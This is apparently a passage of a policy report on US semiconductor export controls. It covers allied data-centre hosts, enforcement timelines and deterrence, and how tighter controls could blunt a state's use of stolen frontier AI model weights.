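None of these controls takes away a chip that China already has. Refusing to repair machines would reduce output gradually as the machines wore out, and banning new ones would mainly limit how fast the factories grow. Neither measure would affect a thief who wanted 1,000 chips next month, but both would affect a government planning to automate AI research with a stolen model over several years, because that programme competes for every good chip the country can make.

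### How American law reaches foreign goods

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers some products that never enter the United States. The rule applies to a product made abroad if its manufacturer used particular US technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain products, destinations or buyers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the versions for chips reach nearly every advanced chip.

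An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to go from Taiwan to Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the version for AI chips in November while scrapping most of the Diffusion Rule. The new control on data centres that serve Chinese customers does not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although sending HBM to China still requires a licence.

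A second method applies US law to a foreign machine if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The US government can lower that share, even to zero. ASML's machines contain American components, so the US government could use either method against the Netherlands, but it has mostly chosen not to. When BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

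The MATCH Act, a bill that the House Select Committee on the CCP supports, would make this threat explicit. The US government would first ask allies to match its controls on critical tools for all of China. If they refused, it would close the gaps itself through the foreign direct product rule, lower limits on US content, or controls on particular uses. The bill would also make clear that servicing a tool covered by US law in an advanced Chinese plant is a violation, even if the original sale was legal.

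Relying on American law alone has serious weaknesses, partly because the law works only if the foreign company knows who its customer is. Although Huawei had been under a strict US ban since 2020, TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for it because the Chinese design firm Sophgo had ordered them as its own. Huawei already had the dies by the time TSMC faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

The law also depends on foreign companies needing American goods. ASML and TSMC need them today, but each new use of the rule gives toolmakers another reason to replace American parts. A used-parts dealer in Shenzhen has little to lose from being cut off from American goods. Without help from Dutch or Japanese customs officers, US investigators would also know much less about what leaves those countries.

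The most successful control, the one on EUV machines, worked through a Dutch decision, which is a good argument for asking allies before acting. But China can keep buying equipment while allies negotiate. ASML's sales record shows that Chinese factories bought large numbers of DUV machines during the years of partial controls.

### The countries that host the chips

A single host country can supply a Chinese company with a large amount of compute. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Aolani Cloud was reportedly installing about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is around 90,000 H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of what IFP estimates all Chinese companies rent abroad.

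The November rule requires licences for such rentals and for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies from the shipment licences. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations. All five governments have so far avoided a confrontation.

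**Malaysia** has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rule. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, his ministry instructed that operators be told not to house or serve those firms.

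Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then said he would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept a rule that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. He was talking about chip production, so his statement doesn't settle how Malaysia would treat a Chinese company that rents servers.

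**Singapore** has offered the most practical help, within limits. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would help the US check how companies use their chips, but that enforcing other countries' export controls is not its role, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. In return, Singapore wants legitimate businesses to have "trusted access" to chips.

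**Indonesia** promised a common position across its ministries, stronger governance of data centres and talks with Washington. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that the country's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, also urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing for. Checking the workload as well as the customer would make it harder to run a stolen model behind a front company, but for now the minister is only asking operators to do this.

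**Thailand's** investment board expected US chip export controls to do the country no harm. In bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), its secretary-general argues that rival countries face the same licences and that Thailand's main digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and AWS. The Thai research institute TDRI is more worried. On 4 December, bangkokbiznews reported that TDRI had warned about projects worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion). TDRI said the risk to each project depends on how much it relies on the technology and how close it is to Chinese companies.

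**Brazil's** government was still assessing the effects the day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) says the rule could affect a supercomputer the government plans to buy and private data centres that receive incentives under the Redata programme. *Data center no Brasil* (Souza) cites ByteDance's data centre in the state of Ceará as an example of the computing that Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

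### What the rule does to their data centres

So far the damage is mainly to unbuilt projects. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously, thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some operators had apparently reserved electricity years ahead, half of it for Chinese clients.

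That is one person's guess, but the region's exposure is large. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data-centre capacity in the ASEAN countries at roughly 32% to 63%. The wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a link.

Local operators also complain about American competition. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that American companies could gain an advantage over everyone else in the Thai market because they don't need the shipment licences. This advantage may help security, since Washington can inspect and punish its own companies more easily. But Thai and Malaysian firms bear much of the burden of the American policy while their American competitors benefit, which weakens the case for asking their governments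 to do more.

Nvidia's reported decision to stop server shipments to four of the countries goes further than the rule, which allows licensed sales. Indonesia's digital ministry said it had received no official notice from the companies, and Singapore's deputy prime minister said on 27 November that his government hadn't confirmed the halt.

### What an ally would need after a theft

If China stole a frontier model, the United States might ask the Netherlands to stop servicing chipmaking machines at SMIC and Malaysia to cut off large Chinese data center tenants.

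Other governments would want evidence, and recent experience is discouraging. Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because its own authorities lack the records to enforce the rules, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's home ministry has complained of getting little help with its investigations from the US Justice Department and FBI despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case.

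Those cases involve serial numbers and invoices, but evidence of stolen weights would be far more sensitive. It might come from a spy in a Chinese laboratory or from intercepted messages, and sharing it with several governments could expose the source. The developer's logs might show that a large file left its network, but not who has it now. Investigators trying to prove that a Chinese service runs a stolen model would have to rule out distillation, which can also make two models behave alike.

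Even a government convinced that it should cooperate needs a law to act under. Singapore can prosecute a company that lies to a supplier about where its servers are going, and police there arrested nine people and charged three in such a case in February 2025. But that offence doesn't cover a data centre that declares its Chinese customer. Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of chips even before the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysia the records it says it lacks and the power to look for a stolen model.

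The Netherlands and Japan can easily restrict tools that already need an export licence, by refusing the next application. Restricting an older machine or its repair may require a new regulation. The Dutch government, for example, announced its DUV controls in March 2023, and they took effect that September.

It is just as hard to settle who would pay for lost business with China. China is one of ASML's biggest customers, and Mustaffa puts Chinese investment in Malaysia at around 38 billion ringgit in the first nine months of this year, compared with about 60 billion from the United States. Malaysia can't afford to lose either. Cash compensation on that scale seems unlikely, but Washington could offer faster licences, an exemption like the one American companies have, or guaranteed deliveries of scarce chips, all of which it controls. Helberg's promise that trustworthy companies will keep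 their access to American technology points in this direction, though so far it only preserves the access they had and doesn't compensate them for losses.

China could also retaliate against governments that cooperate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors and many precision machines. In July 2023, a few months after the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their tool controls, China said it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, it did the same for seven rare earths, and carmakers in several countries soon had to stop some production.

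The Netherlands has already faced Chinese retaliation on its own. In autumn 2025 its government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, partly over fears that technology would leave the country. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. An ally that expects the same treatment will want stockpiles, other suppliers and a promise that its partners will share any shortage. Since December 2023, a European Union law has allowed the bloc to answer economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions, but the law covers only EU members.

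### Has anyone planned a joint response?

The proposals now before Congress deal with supply. In its executive summary, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommends six bills, tighter foundry rules, heavier penalties, and treating the extraction of model capabilities as industrial espionage. None of these recommendations covers what allies should do after someone steals a model's weights. The MATCH Act comes closest, since it would align controls on tools in advance, leaving less to negotiate in a crisis. The five governments' reported statements in November were about smuggling and rented chips, and any private understanding between intelligence agencies would probably stay secret.

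The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for coordinating controls on sensitive technology, is a poor place to make such a plan because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. A small group of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree more easily on tools, fabrication and memory. They would need to decide in advance what evidence is enough, which licences each would suspend and for how long, and what the others would do if China retaliated against one of them. Data-centre hosts would probably want a separate deal, because they can offer different help and stand to lose different things.

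### If the thief passes the weights on

A state with few chips of its own gains a great deal from receiving a stolen model. If such a state received one, the help of different governments would matter. The Netherlands and South Korea have little influence over a country that doesn't make chips, while countries that rent out or resell chips have much more.

American rules would treat recipients very differently depending on whether they are in Country Group D:5. Iran and Belarus are, so their companies face the same limits on remote access as Chinese ones. A state outside the group faces no such limits, though it might still need licences to import chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restores that requirement for two other groups of countries, which cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia. But if the state already has large data centres full of legally bought chips,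 it can run the stolen model at once, and Washington could only threaten to withhold its next delivery of chips.

Such a state might well be an American partner. Its government could deny having the weights or say it had bought a model in good faith, and the United States would have to weigh its response to the theft against its interest in military bases, oil or investment. The partner could also run the model on China's behalf. Serving a Chinese company above the threshold would require a licence, but a government that used the model itself and passed on only the results would be much harder to catch.

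Anyone who receives the stolen weights can make further copies, so a plan aimed at one known thief would soon be out of date. This also gives China a reason to keep the weights to itself, because each partner it gave a copy could leak or resell it, and would give American intelligence another place to look.

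## Would tighter controls after a theft come in time, and at what cost?

If the United States tightened its chip controls only after a theft, the new controls would have to work before the stolen model lost its value. A model already on sale could lose its value in as little as three months. Few controls can reduce the number of chips available to a thief that quickly, and the main exception is cutting off access to rented chips.

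### How long a stolen model keeps its advantage

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until a free model is as good. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used general benchmark scores, and the gap is wider for some uses. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a hacking agency's advantage from a stolen model would last about twice as long.

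Both figures describe models that the public can already use. For a model that its developer is still keeping private,

advantage ≈ time until release + time until a free model catches up

A thief who takes a model three months before its release gets an advantage of about six months, or nine to ten months for hacking. During the first three months, most software makers can't use the model to defend themselves. Early access helps defenders a great deal. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. If the developer never releases the model and only uses it to speed up its own research, the thief keeps the advantage until someone else builds an equally capable model.

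Some of what the thief produces with the stolen model also remains valuable after the model itself stops giving an advantage. Generating 100 billion tokens of training text in a month takes a few thousand chips at most, and a list of unknown software flaws stays useful until someone fixes them. Controls that take effect in the second month would be too late to stop the thief from getting either.

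Tighter controls would affect how quickly a stolen model loses value, because the best free models are Chinese and their developers have relied on rented American chips and on distillation. In May, Anthropic described the American lead as "at least several months", and it thinks closing off both sources could extend the lead to between one and two years. A model stolen under such controls might then keep its advantage for a year or more, which would give the controls longer to work but also make the weights more valuable to steal.

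### How long each measure takes

The legal step can be very quick. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). A letter revoking a licence to sell chips could presumably stop shipments just as fast. But an abrupt order that hurts many innocent customers is hard to keep in place. The models were back after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

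Deciding on a control usually takes far longer than putting it into effect. The Entity Listing of Megaspeed took effect on 23 November, the day BIS filed it, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). But it came 17 months after officials had inspected one of the company's sites. AiSeek reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, so it acted on its suspicions well over a year before the government did.

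The delays below run from the moment the government decides to act.

| Measure | Until it is law | Until the thief has fewer chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked licence, or a letter to one company | Days | Months, as missed deliveries add up | June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Entity Listing | Same day | Months, for the same reason | Megaspeed |
| Cloud cut-off | Three days | About three months for existing rentals | November 2026 rule |
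| Memory controls | Weeks | About two years | Chinese firms stockpiled memory in late 2024, and Huawei is only now running out |
| Tool controls | About six months | Years | Dutch rules announced in March 2023, in force that September |
| Changes to chip design | More than a year | Years, since only new chips have them | Chip Security Act, proposed in 2025 |

The Chip Security Act was still before Congress in mid-November, as part of the annual defence bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that including it in that bill has hindered debate about a measure meant to fix the side effects of earlier controls.

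The table leaves out the time it takes to discover the theft. Suppose China steals a model three months before its release, and the United States takes a month to find out and another month to decide on a response. A cloud cut-off with 90 days' notice then takes effect five months after the theft. China can use the model undisturbed until then, and the control works for only one month before a free model catches up.

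None of these measures takes back chips that China already has. The thief can lose access only to rented chips, or to future chips that need a renewable licence. For 30 days, the November rule also exempts qualifying shipments already in transit, according to Morrison Foerster.

One can estimate what each of the faster measures would remove in its first three months. Against IFP's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents:

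- A complete stop to smuggling would keep out about 120,000 at Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2025, or 2.6% of the total.
- Revoking H200 licences would keep out perhaps 10,000, if shipments continued at the slow pace that Grunewald estimates.
- Ending all Chinese rentals abroad would take away about 1 million, or 22%.

Nearly all of the quick effect therefore comes from cutting off cloud access. This could happen sooner than the November rule's 90 days, because a data centre can disconnect a customer in minutes. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a faster legal route for a related problem. Under a law on economic emergencies, the president could immediately forbid Americans to provide computing services to named foreign organisations. The ban would apply to American cloud companies but not to a Malaysian-owned data centre, which is one reason CNAS also wants Congress to pass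 the Remote Access Security Act.

### Rhodium's scenarios

If controls adopted after a theft are too slow, the alternative is to have strict controls in place beforehand. In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the compute gap, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

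| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the strict scenario's comparison figure for 2027 is six times. Both scenarios require the government to close off smuggling and unregulated rentals. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries among the president's advisers keep Washington from committing to either.

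If the American total stays the same, widening the gap from sixfold to twelvefold would halve China's compute. The next table shows how that would affect the uses of a stolen model, starting from IFP's total. China's total will be larger in 2027, so the real shares would be smaller.

| Use | H100-equivalents, upper estimate | Share of 4.6 million | Share of half that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, fine-tuning, distilling a small model | 1,300 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
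| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Serving a national economy | 400,000 | 9% | 17% |
| AI research on OpenAI's scale in 2025 | 850,000 | 18% | 37% |

Even the controls in the strict scenario would not prevent the small uses. Large-scale reinforcement learning would take three months, about as long as the notice period in the November rule, so controls that began after the theft would mostly come too late to affect it. Strict controls already in place would make it somewhat harder to spare the chips for this training.

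Even slow controls could affect automated AI research and the use of AI across a national economy, because both go on for years. Suppose the largest American developer holds a quarter of American compute, and China devotes all its chips to research with a stolen model. If America had six times China's compute, China would have two-thirds as much as that developer. If America had twelve times as much, China would have one-third. If AI did nearly all the labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that this doubling of the gap would cut China's research pace from two-thirds of the developer's to one-third. No country could pool all its chips, so both figures overstate China's pace.

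By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, fast growth in that production would cut the gap from 17 times to five times. A government facing a theft that year could do little about factories already running.

### The case for tightening first

Anthropic argues that the United States should tighten controls now because an advantage in compute grows. In its view, the country with more chips can run more experiments and so finds more ways to get better results from each chip. Anthropic cites one forecast that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2027, and another that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthens the controls. The second forecast is close to Rhodium's figure for strict enforcement.

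Dario Amodei adds a safety-related reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Rhodium Group points out that, on this view, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Free Chinese models are about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could use up the whole lead. Theft makes this worse because a thief could use the stronger model during the wait. Strict chip controls would at least limit how much research the thief could do with it.

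Tightening controls early also avoids every delay in the table above, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. This seems a good argument for acting early against uses that need hundreds of thousands of chips, but it doesn't apply to the other uses.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here, since free Chinese models compete with its own. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the company that asked for them. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in selling chips, so the dispute has to be decided on the evidence.

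### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Some evidence supports Jensen Huang's argument that export controls speed up China's own chip development. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) cites a February analysis in *American Affairs Journal*, which found that China's makers of chipmaking equipment were more mature than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier. Huawei is also building factories in Shenzhen for 7-nanometre chips.

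Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes, such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own efforts. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H200s this year also suggests that it would pursue self-reliance even if American chips were available. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance under the most likely American policy.

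The effort has not yet produced competitive chips. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes a forecast that China won't make a chip as good as the H100 until late 2027, five years after Nvidia. But the gap is smaller when Huawei's chips are used to run a stolen model.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. Even if he is completely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and that a softer policy would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both policies, and strict controls give the larger gap in 2027. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under both policies, strict controls give the larger gap in both years. So a softer policy would at best match strict controls by 2030. Huang could still be right about the years after that, when no export control could constrain a China with a strong chip industry.

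Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, makes the more moderate criticism that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, so the government should combine targeted restrictions with investment at home. This is a reasonable objection to long-term policy. But a delay is enough against a thief, because a stolen model is out of date within a year or two even on the most optimistic view of the American lead.

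### Revenue, leverage and retaliation

Export controls cost American companies money. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists compliance costs and lost market share, and warns that foreign suppliers can fill the gap where European and Asian rules are looser. That risk is greater for chipmaking tools than for AI chips, which American law already covers almost everywhere. The $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule gives some idea of the scale, although part of the loss falls on Asian operators.

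Selling chips with conditions might also preserve US leverage. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes the Trump administration's approach as a hedge in which approved Chinese customers get chips, while the US government takes a share of the revenue and keeps some influence. Critics reply that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

Washington has more ways to respond to a theft if Chinese companies rent their chips than if they own them. Once a company has bought H200s, Washington can punish a later theft only by refusing the next order. A company that rents from an American cloud provider can lose access the same day. Rhodium's transactional scenario would therefore let the United States cut off access after a theft. It would also give the United States a wider compute lead than it has without enforcement, though a much smaller one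 than under strict controls. Cutting off access would work only if China had come to depend on the rented chips for work it couldn't quickly move home.

China has threatened to retaliate. The day after BIS announced the November rule, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary steps (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both outlets are state media, and neither ministry specified any measures.

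But China has an obvious way to respond, which is to resume its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that the suspension would expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January. Xi Jinping nonetheless received Trump very warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, although *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

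The risk of retaliation gives Washington a reason to wait for a theft before tightening controls further. New controls would be easier to justify to allies and American companies if the government could point to stolen weights. But it might be unable to share the evidence, and any quick uses of the stolen weights would be over by the time it tightened controls.

### Scarce chips as a reason to steal

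Chip controls encourage China to look for ways to get or save compute. CNAS describes three: smuggling, renting or making chips; industrial espionage; and distillation through accounts that break the American developers' rules.

Distillation is easier than theft, and Chinese companies do a lot of it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges came to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is at least 23 times as many as DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

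Distillation mainly saves China the training runs and experiments needed to build a model that gives good answers, and stealing the weights saves the same things. Distillation also spares some of China's limited compute because American servers generate the data, as CNAS argues, but this saving is small. At the speeds estimated for the illustrative model, generating all those tokens would take roughly 50 to 1,700 H100-equivalents for three months, well under a thousandth of what China has.

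Chip controls also limit distillation, as Anthropic and CNAS both argue, because a developer needs compute to train on another model's answers. But the amount needed is modest. Training a model of the illustrative size on 400 billion tokens takes about 7,000 H100-days, so the 600 H100s needed to hold it for ordinary training could finish in about 12 days. Controls have more effect on the earlier step of building a model good enough to learn from the answers, which takes far more compute.

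Whether controls make theft more attractive overall depends on what the thief wants the model for. A country with half as much compute takes about twice as long to train its own equivalent, so a stolen copy saves it about twice as much time. If it wants the model for hacking, it can use the copy as freely as before, so the controls only strengthen its motive to steal. If it wants to automate AI research, it also has half as many chips for that work, which offsets some or all of the extra motive.

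It is unclear how much tighter controls would increase theft, since China would have reasons to steal a model like Mythos however many chips it had. But Chinese developers' use of distillation shows that they respond quickly when a shortcut is available. Developers of models like Mythos should therefore expect more attempts to steal their weights as chips become harder to get and distillation becomes harder to do. They should improve their security before the controls tighten.

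### Could a threat prevent the theft?

Washington could announce in advance that it will tighten controls if China steals a model. CNAS proposes a similar policy against distillation. Under its plan, the government would first sanction the intermediaries that resell access to American models and bar American companies from providing computing power to the Chinese developers involved. If the developers continued, it would freeze their assets and cut them off from the American financial system. The State Department would tell Beijing and the companies beforehand which conduct would trigger each step.

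A threat of this kind deters a thief who weighs costs and benefits only if

chance of being identified × chance that Washington follows through × loss > gain from the theft

With a 30% chance of identification and a 50% chance of follow-through, China's loss from tighter controls would have to be almost seven times its gain from the theft for the threat to deter it. These percentages are only examples, but China has reason to doubt both that it would be identified and that the threat would be carried out.

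Distillation is much easier to trace to a culprit than weight theft, because it leaves logs of prompts and accounts on American servers. A competent intelligence service might copy a model's weights without anyone learning who did it, and then run them where the United States can't monitor their use.

The US government's record of following through on controls is mixed. The rule on subsidiaries of listed companies had already been suspended for a year when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, until 10 January 2027, the day of the truce deadline. China could reasonably conclude that it can bargain controls away. The November rule suggests otherwise, since BIS issued it days before a summit, but Rhodium reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had to write and direct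 it.

China does have something to lose from tighter controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that stopping the spiral of export controls was "very important for China". But a threat works only if Washington holds something back. If it cuts off most rented chips in February anyway, it can't threaten to do so after a theft, and if China expects controls to keep tightening whatever it does, it has no reason to refrain from theft. Strict controls before a theft therefore weaken the threat of stricter ones afterwards. Washington could still threaten financial sanctions, which it has mostly not used against China's big AI companies, but these would provoke the strongest retaliation.

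Russia and North Korea have even less to lose, since both already face embargoes. A criminal group has no imports of its own to protect.

A threat to tighten controls would probably work best if Washington tied it to conduct that is hard to hide, such as publishing the stolen weights, giving them to another government or selling a service based on them. Washington could then make the threat without having to detect the theft. China could still study the model and use it for hacking in secret, but it would have a reason not to spread it.
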